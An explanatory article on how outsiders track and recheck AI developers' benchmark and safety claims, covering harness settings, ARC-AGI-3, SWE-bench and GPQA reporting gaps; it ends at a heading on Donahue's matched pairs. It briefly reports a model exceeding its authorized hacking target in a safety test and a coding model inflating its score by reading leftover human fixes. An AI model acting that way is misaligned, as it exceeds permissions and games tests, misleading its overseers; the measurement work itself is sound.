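# Independent tracking of AI developers' benchmark and safety claims over time

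## What developers claim and who checks it

Companies that build large AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, publish test results and safety claims with each new model. Most of the results come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. In independent tracking, outsiders save copies of these claims, rerun the tests, and compare the claims with the new results over months and years. A tracker is a person or organization that repeatedly records claims, reruns tests, or does both.

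Outsiders track developers' claims because a company selling a model also chooses the tests, runs them and decides which results to publish. The company's score for its own model is called self-reported (or first-party), and anyone else's score for that model is called independent (or third-party). Readers can usually find only one of the two. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and found that, for 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, a single party had reported all the results.

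### From question set to headline

OpenAI released the model GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a score of 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics that experts wrote to be hard to answer with a quick web search. Producing that score involves a series of decisions, and changing almost any of them could change the result.

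Testers first have to settle which model to test, since one product name can cover several. OpenAI's post compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI notes in a footnote that the version of Sol in ordinary ChatGPT chat differs slightly from the one it compared. OpenAI ran its tests in a research environment or through its API, the interface programmers use, and warns that ChatGPT may give slightly different output.

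Testers also choose the prompt, the text that the model receives. Epoch AI, a research organization that runs several benchmarks itself, gives the model no standing instructions or worked examples and has it reason before it answers. On a programming test called FrontierCode, OpenAI added a message telling Astra to follow the conventions of the existing code and avoid needless files. OpenAI says it did not tune that message to the test. Testers also set the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. Epoch keeps each developer's default, while Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models, uses 0 for models that answer directly and 0.6 for models that reason first, unless the developer recommends another value.

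The software around a model during a test, called a harness, sets the model's prompts, tools, memory and limits. For a multiple-choice quiz, the harness is little more than a script, but it matters far more when the model works as an agent, taking many steps on its own. In one Artificial Analysis test of office work, the agent gets an offline computer, one tool for running code, and at most 500 turns per task. OpenAI ran Astra on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 in its own harness and changed two settings "to better match real-world performance", a kind of change that people are likely to dispute.

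The number of attempts allowed can affect a benchmark score as much as the choice of model. On SRE-Bench, where models must work out what a program does without its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four.

Scores also depend on the model's effort setting. Reasoning models write out intermediate working before they answer, and this setting controls how much. OpenAI's scores are "the maximum at any effort", meaning the best result across the settings tried. That is a reasonable way to show what a model can do, but it has a small upward bias, because the highest of several noisy measurements tends to be above the true value. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that raising the cap on an agent's computing budget changes its measured capability, and even how fast the whole field appears to progress. The effort testers put into getting a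 model's best performance is called elicitation.

Scores also depend on how answers are graded. Epoch gives no points for GPQA Diamond answers that aren't in the required format. Three older models scored between 13% and 15%, well below the 25% expected from blind guessing, because they formatted their answers badly. Testers often use another AI model to grade essays and spreadsheets. To limit any bias toward a grader's own model family, Artificial Analysis uses models from three companies to grade its office-work test. When Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the graders behind its main index in August, scores rose slightly although the models being tested had not changed.

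A headline score can be an average of several tests. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. In OpenAI's launch table, Astra scores 61.2 on version 4.1.1 of the index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.7. By late November the index had reached version 5.0.1, with a different mix of tests, so the 61.2 can't be compared with current scores. Even a score reported for one named benchmark may cover only a subset of it. Reuel and colleagues traced the claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, to an Artificial Analysis run of MATH-500, a smaller set within the MATH family. They also found that 96.5% of the results in their collection lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test.

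### Pass@1, majority voting and standard error

Suppose a model takes a test of four questions and tries each one five times.

| Question | Correct attempts out of 5 | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | right |
| 2 | 4 | right |
| 3 | 3 | right |
| 4 | 1 | wrong |

Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. When a model attempts each question several times, testers estimate pass@1 by averaging over all attempts. If it attempts four questions five times each and 13 of the 20 answers are correct, pass@1 is 65%. Majority voting counts only the model's most common answer to each question, so the score is 75% if that answer is correct for three of the four. Pass@5 gives credit for a question when any of the five attempts succeeds, so the same 20 answers would score 100% if every question had at least one correct answer.

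The standard error is how far a score would typically move if someone reran the test with a fresh set of similar questions. Here the success rates per question are 100%, 80%, 60% and 20%, and their standard deviation, a measure of spread, is about 34 percentage points. Dividing by the square root of the number of questions gives a standard error of 34 / √4, or 17 points, which makes a four-question test nearly useless. With 200 questions and the same spread, it falls to 34 / √200, or 2.4 points. A range of two standard errors either side of the score covers the true value about 95% of the time. With only one attempt at each of the 200 questions, the standard error would be 3.4 points instead of 2.4. More attempts reduce it, but never to zero, because the choice of questions is itself partly luck.

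By the same arithmetic, Astra's 96.0% would carry a standard error of about 1.4 points if each of the 198 questions was attempted once. OpenAI's table lists Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 95.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 94.6%. Astra leads Sol by about three questions, so the order of the three models on this test means very little.

Some differences between self-reported and independent scores are too large to be due to chance. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch ran the test 16 times and measured 55%, plus or minus 3 points. A self-reported score and an independent score for the same model on the same benchmark form a matched pair. The reporting gap is the self-reported score minus the independent one, which is 10 points here. Epoch attributed the gap to differences in test settings but could not identify which ones, because score reports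 often omit the prompt and the temperature.

### Four kinds of claim

Developers make most of their claims about a model in its launch post and its system card, the document that reports its capability and safety tests. The claims come in four kinds, which need different checks.

A *capability score*, such as the 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, measures how well a model performs a task. Anyone with the questions, an account and a modest budget can rerun that test.

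A *safety score* measures how often a model does something harmful or unauthorized, or how well it resists attempts to make it do so. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible hacking task and measures how often it goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. Astra did so in 0% of cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, did so in 48%. These scores are calculated the same way as capability scores, but they are harder to check because OpenAI designed the test itself and an outsider may need a version of the model without safeguards, which ordinary customers do not get. A score of zero is also reassuring only to the extent that the test could provoke the bad behavior.

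A *threshold judgement* is a developer's decision about whether a model has reached a level of dangerous ability that the developer defined beforehand. Developers can use such a judgement to reassure people that a model is below the level, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that ties such levels to protective measures. Before the release, OpenAI had explained that a model is at that level if it meets either of two conditions. It must be able to find unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working attacks on them without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Neither condition includes a benchmark or a percentage. OpenAI used test scores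 and expert assessments as evidence, but people still had to decide how many systems count as "many" and how well protected a system must be to count as "hardened", so two careful readers could accept every score in the system card and disagree about the judgement.

A *promise about conduct* concerns what the company will do. In the Astra launch post, OpenAI said it planned to widen access for people defending computer systems, with less restrictive safeguards, "in the coming weeks". It also said it was telling the maintainers of the affected software about two previously unknown flaws that Astra had found during testing. A checker needs the original wording, its date, and later evidence of what the company did, because there is no test to re-run. A phrase like "the coming weeks" also leaves the deadline open to dispute.

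### What counts as tracking

Tracking requires a dated record of the claim, a measurement that the developer does not control, and repetition.

The date matters because developers revise what they publish. OpenAI (2026) lists changes made to the Astra system card after release. On September 22, OpenAI noted that it had updated some of its alignment tests, which check whether a model stays within its instructions and limits, and that an appendix now contained Astra's results on the new versions. A week later it added another appendix. OpenAI disclosed these edits, but anyone who cites the Astra system card still has to say which version they mean. They can do this by citing a snapshot, which is a dated and unaltered copy.

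Control over an evaluation means choosing the settings, running the test and deciding whether to publish the results. Many public leaderboards lack independent control because they accept results that developers submit. Epoch's database separates its own runs from results taken from outside sources, for which it relies on the leaderboards' maintainers to verify what they receive.

Tracking differs from an audit because it is repeated. An auditor with access to staff and internal files may examine one model in much more depth than any tracker does. But a single audit cannot show whether a developer's reporting gap is growing or shrinking, or whether the developer keeps its promises over time.

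Pre-release testing under contract is harder to classify. The tester gets access to a model before the public does, sometimes with its safeguards off, which trackers relying on public access can't match. An organization that tests successive models this way and reports the results over time is doing a form of tracking, but it needs the developer's consent, and the agreement may limit what it publishes.

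### The main bodies

Epoch AI, which is funded mainly by philanthropic grants, runs tests such as GPQA Diamond and the advanced mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. For most of them, it publishes logs showing each answer and its score. Artificial Analysis covers a wider range of models and tests and is best known for its Intelligence Index. The ARC Prize Foundation makes the ARC-AGI puzzles, which require a model to work out unfamiliar rules, and tests new models on them. OpenAI's launch post for Astra quoted the foundation's Greg Kamradt calling it "the best model we've ever tested".

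METR, a nonprofit research group, estimates the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. On LMArena, users ask a question, see two anonymous answers, and vote for the better one, and the site ranks models by these votes. There is no answer key, so the ranking reflects which answers people prefer, not whether the answers are correct.

The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from many institutions, collects results instead of producing its own. Its public database, *Evaluation Cards*, treats every published result as a claim, marks whether the developer or an outsider produced it, and puts a snapshot date on every page. In June 2026, the database held results from 31 reporting organizations.

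The US government's AI testing center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and has since changed its name again. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the current remit as voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified tests of abilities that may threaten national security, such as cyberattack and making biological or chemical weapons. NIST has recently published assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, two Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, so a tester can examine them without the developer's permission.

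AISI, its British counterpart, tests leading models for similar dangers and tries to break their safeguards. It describes itself as an "independent technical partner to labs". In December 2025 it published its first Frontier AI Trends Report, which drew on two years of testing, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025).

Both governments need developers' cooperation to test unreleased models, and AISI turned out to need Washington's as well. In May 2026 CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued on renegotiated terms, as Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In June President Trump signed an order for voluntary federal vetting of the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, as O'Brien (2026) described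 in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. The White House finalized the framework in August but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them, according to press reports that Kelly (2026) summarized in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. By October 11 it had restored AISI's access to unreleased models, as Butcher (2026) wrote in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, citing The Telegraph. The two companies had launched the models in question on September 22, so AISI could in principle have tested the public versions as a customer, but testing them without their safeguards would still have required the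 developers' help.

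## When two scores are comparable

Two benchmark scores are comparable when they were produced with the same model version, benchmark version, harness, and sampling and effort settings. Sampling settings include the temperature, the number of attempts, and the rule for combining several attempts into one score.

A matched pair meets only part of this standard. Its two scores share a model name and a benchmark name, but those names may refer to different models, questions or software, so the reporting gap can be large even if both parties measured correctly. Checking a developer's claim requires copying the developer's method as closely as possible and changing only who runs the test, while ranking models requires keeping the method fixed and changing only the model. Developers rarely publish enough detail for a perfect match, so a tracker has to judge which differences are big enough to matter.

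### The o3 scores on FrontierMath

In December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, then its most advanced reasoning model, and said it had solved over 25% of FrontierMath with aggressive computing settings. Epoch AI built the benchmark with funding from OpenAI. After OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested the released model and measured roughly 10%, a reporting gap of about 15 points. Current models solve most of FrontierMath, so neither score is a good measure of AI today, but the case shows that two scores matched by model name and benchmark can still differ in several less obvious ways.

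Epoch and OpenAI probably used different problems. Epoch tested o3 on a set of 290, while OpenAI's figure seems to have come from an earlier set of 180. A quarter of 180 is 45, so if the larger set contained nearly all of the smaller one, a model that solved those 45 problems and failed every new one would still have scored about 15%. On that assumption, the change of problems could explain only part of the drop to 10%.

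The model had changed as well. ARC Prize, which had tested the December version on its own puzzles, stated in April 2025 that OpenAI had confirmed the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and product use. Epoch also thought OpenAI might have used a stronger harness or more computing time. OpenAI's 25% may well have been accurate for the system it tested in December, but it was a poor guide to the model customers got four months later.

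Even when a developer publishes a model's weights, two scores for that model may not be comparable, because many companies host such models and some do it badly. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts. One of them, GLM-4.6, scored around 80% with the best hosts and below 40% with the worst, according to a chart in The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. Some hosts cut answers short or refused requests that came too quickly. Epoch counted failed requests as wrong answers in this experiment, which it avoids in its regular benchmark runs, so the spread mostly reflects faulty service. A fault that was harder to notice occurred when Epoch used Amazon's hosting service through an intermediary. The effort setting never reached Amazon, so gpt-oss 120B performed the same at low, medium and high effort.

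### SWE-bench Verified from release to release

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problem reports from open-source Python projects. The model edits the project's code, and automated tests check whether the fix works. Developers regularly featured the benchmark in launch announcements but kept changing how they ran it. OpenAI has since dropped the benchmark and explained its decision in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*.

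| Models | Tasks | Other settings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 | Tools for running commands, editing files and planning |
| Claude 4 | 500 | No planning tool; reasoning off |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 500 | Apparently as for Claude 4; average of 5 runs |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 500 | Reasoning on; average of 25 runs |
| Claude Mythos and Opus 4.7 | 500 | Maximum reasoning effort; average of 5 runs |
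| OpenAI's models from o3-mini on | 477 | Average of 4 runs for o3-mini |
| Gemini 3 | Apparently 500 | Tools for running commands, handling files and submitting; average of 10 runs |

Leaving out tasks usually has a small effect. OpenAI skipped 23 because it couldn't get them to run reliably on its systems. If a model solved 80% of the other 477, its score on all 500 would be 76.3% if it failed every skipped task and 80.9% if it solved them all. The true score is probably near the middle of that range or higher, since the skipped tasks are awkward to run but not necessarily hard to solve. Epoch AI leaves 16 tasks out of its own version of the test for the same reason. In *SWE-bench Verified*, it calculates that leaving them out would move GPT-5 Mini's score on a public leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%.

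The number of runs matters even less, because extra runs only make the average steadier. Suppose 100 of the 500 tasks are coin flips for a model, and it always solves or always fails the rest. The score from a single run would then typically be off by about 1 point. Averaging 5 runs reduces that to 0.45 points, and averaging 25 to 0.2.

Reasoning and tools can change what a model is able to do. Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 with reasoning and Opus 4.5 apparently without it, so the difference between their scores reflects both a better model and more thinking time. In the table Anthropic published with Opus 4.6, only the scores for Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 came from the same setup.

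OpenAI made a similar change on AIME, a mathematics competition that developers use as a benchmark. It reported scores based on a majority vote over 64 answers for its model o1 and over 8 answers for o3. With GPT-5 it seems to have dropped the vote and added tools. In a footnote, OpenAI warned readers not to compare scores achieved with tools directly to scores achieved without them, but many people see the score without the footnote.

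Developers can make changes like these without meaning to mislead. If three of ten runs fail in the week before a launch, the team may average the other seven. Even so, part of the apparent trend in scores comes from changes in method.

Independent scores have the same problem. On February 12, 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its SWE-bench Verified harness, the limit on how much text a model may process, and the computing environment in which tasks run. It then retested important models, and their scores rose significantly. A reporting gap calculated from Epoch's old scores would have shrunk with the new ones, even though the models and the developers' claims had not changed, because some of the gap had come from Epoch's setup.

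Epoch handled the change well by giving the new setup a version number (2.0.0), publishing a list of changes, and removing older results from its default graph. Its environment also deletes each project's later history, which contains the human programmers' fixes. The Decoder reported that the small coding model IQuest-Coder got an inflated score on a misconfigured test that left this history in place, because the model looked up the existing solutions.

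The effect of the setup depends heavily on the kind of test. Epoch AI varied the prompt and the temperature for gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond and got averages between 74% and 80%. The test has only 198 questions, so chance could explain that spread. On SWE-bench Verified, where the model works as an agent, changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open model, by up to 15.

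### Two settings on ARC-AGI-3

The largest harness effect so far comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. A model plays one move at a time on a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells. It gets no instructions, so it has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by trial and error.

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines a model's score by comparing its number of moves with that of a typical successful human tester. The score for each level is the human's number of moves divided by the model's, squared. If the human needs 10 moves and the model needs 100, the model gets (10/100)², or 1%. Later levels count for more, and the final score is the average over all games. The foundation published 25 games as a demonstration. Its official scores come from 55 other "semi-private" games, which it sends to companies' models during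 tests but doesn't publish. At launch the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%.

ARC Prize's standard harness gives every model the same short instruction to win, and no tools or advice. The model can include notes to itself in its reply, which the harness passes on to the next turn.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% under these conditions. OpenAI found this odd for a model that had solved open problems in mathematics, and examined the game records. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the trouble to the model's memory. Sol reasons privately before it replies, and the harness discarded that reasoning after every move. Sol could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began deleting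 the oldest messages, including Sol's early moves.

OpenAI turned on two API settings that it also uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from turn to turn. The other, called compaction, summarizes the older part of a long conversation instead of deleting it. With both on, Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI reported only one score for the two settings together, so the effect of each is unclear.

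The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with the 30.2% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The two scores differ in both harness and questions, because Opus 5 had played the semi-private games. Correcting for the questions is difficult because the sources disagree about which set is harder. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the public games are easier, but ARC Prize later wrote in its testing policy that they are harder and that it expects higher scores on the semi-private set. With the standard harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, which is consistent with the public games being easier.

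### GPT-6 Astra under both harnesses

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it on the semi-private games with the standard harness and with what it calls the Provider Adapter, which uses the memory features that a model's developer designed for that model. For Astra, these are the two settings that OpenAI had recommended in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and cost at every effort level.

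| Effort setting | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness (rounded) | Cost, Provider Adapter (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

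Astra's best score with the adapter is 37 points above its best with the standard harness, and the adapter run was cheaper. Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort. Across effort levels, its scores varied by 45 points with the standard harness but by only about 3 with the adapter, so a statement such as "more effort adds 45 points" would be true of Astra only with the standard harness.

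ARC Prize runs each test only once, so small differences in the table mean little. For example, it is hard to say whether Astra is really better with no effort than with low effort in the standard harness. The difference between the two harnesses is too large to be due to chance, since with 55 games the standard error of a 62.7% score is at most about 6.5 points.

Many reports of the launch compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Sol had used the standard harness and Astra the adapter, and acknowledged that TNW's launch coverage had made the same comparison without mentioning this difference. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%.

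| Model | Standard harness | With the developer's memory settings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% (semi-private games) | 38.3% (public games, run by OpenAI) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% (semi-private games) | 99.9% (semi-private games) |

If the model is changed first and then the harness, the model accounts for 55 of the 92 points between 7.8% and 99.9%, and the harness for 37. Reversing the order would probably give a different split. The memory settings added 25 points for Sol on the public games and 37 for Astra on the semi-private ones, so a tracker can't convert scores between harnesses by adding a fixed amount.

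The claim that Astra plays more efficiently than people also depends on the harness. ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, but it measured this with the adapter.

### The argument for a standard harness

ARC Prize argues for a standard harness because *ARC-AGI-3* is meant to measure how well a model handles problems that nobody prepared it for. A score that rises because someone prepared the model for these particular games would not measure that.

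A harness can contain such preparation. An engineer who has seen the games can write hints into the instructions or choose tools that suit them, and the score then partly measures the engineer's work. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games and then tried those harnesses on the whole public set. On a variant of one game, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without it. ARC Prize concluded that gains from such harnesses don't carry over to unseen games, but its example only partly supports this. Neither game was among the three that the researchers had worked on, so the harness carried over to one unfamiliar game and failed on another. The example still supports the worry that a tailored harness makes a score hard to interpret, since the gain depends on which games suit the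 harness.

Using the same harness for every model also keeps differences in developers' own harnesses from affecting the ranking. If each developer brings its own, a difference in scores may reflect the models or the amount of work that went into the software around them. Other testers reason the same way. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes running every model in one simple harness on a harder coding test. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* lists Claude Opus 5 first at 97.0%, with DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol less than a point behind. All three ran in the same harness, so the small differences among them at least don't come from using different ones.

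The last premise is that a minimal harness leaves out nothing a generally intelligent system should need. People solved these games the first time they saw them, without tools or coaching. ARC Prize argues that if a model needs special support to do the same, that need is a finding about the model.

### The reply that it under-elicits models

In its reply, OpenAI mainly argues that a minimal harness can take away something important. OpenAI trains its models to keep their private reasoning during a conversation, and its products work that way. A harness that deletes the reasoning after each move puts the model in a situation that it wasn't trained for and that most users never see. The comparison with people arguably supports OpenAI. ARC Prize's human testers had no notepad, but they could remember what they had been thinking one move earlier, which the model couldn't do under the standard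 harness.

The worry about hidden preparation doesn't apply to the two settings either, because they contain no information about the games. ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet largely accepted this. According to The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses that were built for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format, but allowed general API settings that any customer can use and that weren't developed for ARC-AGI-3.

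Testing models with the same software is not necessarily fair, because the software can handicap some models more than others. The Decoder reported a dispute over whether ARC Prize had connected to Sol through an older type of OpenAI interface, without features that Anthropic's interface already offered. Epoch AI cites a report by the Chinese developer MiniMax that its model scored 23 points higher on tau-bench, a test of customer-service tasks, through MiniMax's own interface than through the common one. For OpenAI's models on SWE-bench Verified, the reported gain from the newer interface is at most 3%. OpenAI advises testers against using the older interface, Chat Completions, but Epoch AI's methodology notes list it for OpenAI's models.

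The reply is convincing as a criticism of how people read Sol's 7.8%. That score was a poor measure of what Sol could do for a paying customer. It would also have been a poor basis for deciding whether a model had reached a dangerous level of ability, where an underestimate can do more harm than an overestimate.

A tracker that uses whatever settings each developer recommends gives the companies it is supposed to check control over part of the measurement. OpenAI, for example, advises people who compare models to rely on tests that use its preferred settings. Chollet's rule limits this control by excluding anything built for the benchmark, but someone has to judge how general a feature is. The setup can greatly change the result. TNW reported that Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, completed all the levels when Nvidia ran it in a harness of its own.

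What counts as part of the model rather than the harness also changes over time. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that companies will build the best general ideas from harnesses into their own systems. This already happened with step-by-step reasoning, which began as a technique that outsiders added to models. ARC Prize can't see what happens behind a company's API, so even its standard harness tests a model together with some unseen software.

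Astra, however, scored 62.7% under the same restrictions as Sol. ARC Prize found that Astra had invented a compact shorthand for its notes, recording the positions of objects, the rules it had discovered and the moves it planned next. Good notes can make up for part of the lost reasoning. Scores with the standard harness therefore measure how well a model copes with a poor memory. This is useful to know about an agent, but it is a narrower ability than the general intelligence that ARC Prize wants to measure.

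### Publishing both scores

ARC Prize publishes both results and labels each one. This is better than choosing one harness, because the standard harness compares models under equal restrictions, while the adapter shows what a customer can get by using the developer's ordinary features. Chollet conceded that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", but considered this acceptable if ARC Prize reports the settings and costs clearly.

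Anyone checking a developer's claim needs both scores to avoid mistaking a difference in settings for exaggeration. OpenAI's launch post gave Astra almost 100% with OpenAI's own settings. The reporting gap is close to zero against ARC Prize's adapter result, so the claim holds up for that setup. Against the standard harness, the gap is about 37 points, which alone would suggest that OpenAI had greatly exaggerated. A tracker should first repeat the test with the developer's settings to find out whether the claim is true. A second run with a common harness can then show how much the result depends on those settings. Epoch offers something similar for coding. Its default harness for SWE-bench Verified includes file-editing tools in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's style, and Epoch also publishes some results from the companies' own coding products, Claude Code and Codex.

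Testing every model with two harnesses is expensive. At retail prices, ARC Prize's six runs of Astra with the standard harness cost about $240,000, and the six with the adapter cost about $118,000. All twelve exceeded the limit of $10,000 per run in its testing policy. One run with each harness would have been enough for the main comparison and cost about $45,000, but even that is a lot for a small nonprofit to spend on every new model.

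Each score also has to keep its harness label. ARC Prize's *Results* lists a single ARC-AGI-3 figure for each model without naming the harness. GPT-6's 99.95% and GPT-5.6's 7.78% appear in the same column, so readers may make the comparison that ARC Prize's two-harness report was designed to prevent. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 had reached 100% and Claude Fable 5.2 97.72%. Scores this close to the maximum no longer distinguish the best models, whereas Astra was still 37 points below the maximum on the standard harness. The most useful addition to the table would be an adapter score for GPT-5.6 Sol on the semi-private games, which would show how much OpenAI's models improved between July and September when both could use their normal memory.

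## How far self-reported and independent scores differ

ARC-AGI-3 shows how far one model's score can move when a tester changes the harness. Measuring the general gap between developers' scores and independent ones requires many matched pairs, and few exist. Epoch AI compared eight models and found no significant gap. Sam Donahue, a research fellow, compared 194 matched pairs and found that developers' scores were 5 points higher on average. The EvalEval Coalition found that about half of the results it could compare across organizations differed by more than 5% of the scale. Part of the disagreement arises because each project compared different scores and matched the test settings with different care.

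### Eight models on GPQA Diamond

Epoch AI picked the best model from each of eight developers among those it had tested on GPQA Diamond. It then looked up each model's score in the developer's launch post, paper or documentation. Mistral had not published one, so Epoch used a score from another evaluator that Mistral had endorsed.

| Model | Self-reported | Epoch | Gap (points) | Epoch's standard error | z | p-value |
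|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 | −0.06 | 0.95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
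| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 | 0.15 | 0.88 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 (not Mistral's own) | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 | −1.00 | 0.32 |

For each model, Epoch divided the gap by the standard error of its own score. GPT-5's gap of 1.2 points, divided by a standard error of 2.2, gives a z of 0.55. If the two scores differed only by chance, a gap at least that large would occur 59% of the time, so the p-value is 0.59. Epoch counted a gap as significant if its p-value was below 0.05, which requires a z above 1.96 or below -1.96. None of the eight gaps comes close to that threshold, and Epoch concluded that "systematic over-estimation is rare".

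The test could not have caught a small overestimate. A gap had to exceed 1.96 standard errors to count, which is 3.9 points for Grok 4 and 6.3 for Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek R1. Epoch would miss a true gap of that size about half the time. A true gap would have to be about 2.8 standard errors, or between 5.6 and 9 points, for Epoch to have an 80% chance of catching it. Epoch mentions that a developer could raise its score by taking a majority vote over many answers, and says it found no evidence of this, but the test would not have detected a vote that added 2 or 3 points.

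The choice of models also affects the result. With one model per developer, Opus 4.1 represents Anthropic, and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is excluded. Sonnet's gap of 10 points, with a standard error of 3, would have given a z of 3.3 and a p-value of about 0.001.

Testing each model separately also ignores the direction of the gaps. Seven of the eight scores were the developers' own, and six of those seven are higher than Epoch's. The seven gaps average 1.1 points, or about two questions out of 198, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point. The standard error of the average is therefore 1.0 / √7, or 0.38 points, which puts the average 3.0 standard errors above zero. For seven observations, that gives a p-value of about 0.02.

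Combining Epoch's own standard errors instead gives the average a standard error of about 1.0 point and raises the p-value to 0.26. The two calculations disagree because the gaps are much closer together than Epoch's standard errors imply. If those standard errors were correct for the gaps, seven gaps as small as these would occur only about 4% of the time.

### Two tests, one set of questions

Epoch's standard errors are too large for judging the gap between the two scores because they include luck that affects both scores equally. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates data noise, which is luck in the choice of questions, from prediction noise, which is variation in a model's answers to the same question. Data noise matters when a tester wants to know how a model would do on new questions. But OpenAI and Epoch gave GPT-5 the same 198 questions, so data noise cancels out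 when one score is subtracted from the other.

Suppose a model always gets 145 of the 198 questions right, always gets 13 wrong, and has an even chance on the other 40. Its expected score is 83.3%. Over 16 runs, the number Epoch usually does on this benchmark, the ordinary standard error is about 2.1 points, close to GPT-5's figure in the table. Nearly all of that is data noise. The prediction noise in a single run is √(40 × 0.25) / 198, or 1.6 points, and averaging 16 runs cuts it to 0.4. If the developer also averaged 16 runs, a gap of 1.1 points would be significant. If the developer ran the test once, the threshold would be 3.2 points, still below the 4 to 6 points required by Epoch's test.

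Epoch AI could run this more sensitive test with its existing logs, which show how often a model's answers change between runs. The developer would only need to state how many runs went into its score. But the test would also pick up trivial differences in prompts and settings, so more gaps would be statistically significant even if no developer had been dishonest.

The same caution applies to the average gap of 1.1 points, which excludes Mistral. Including Mistral lowers the average to 0.7 and raises the p-value to about 0.3. Leaving Mistral out is reasonable, since Mistral didn't produce the score, but a result that depends on excluding one of eight models is fragile. A gap of two questions also has innocent explanations. For example, a developer that is less strict than Epoch about answer format would get a slightly higher score from identical answers.

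Repeating the comparison on today's models would reveal less. Several of them score around 95% on GPQA Diamond, and a developer can't overstate a true score of 95% by more than 5 points.

### Donahue's 194 matched pairs

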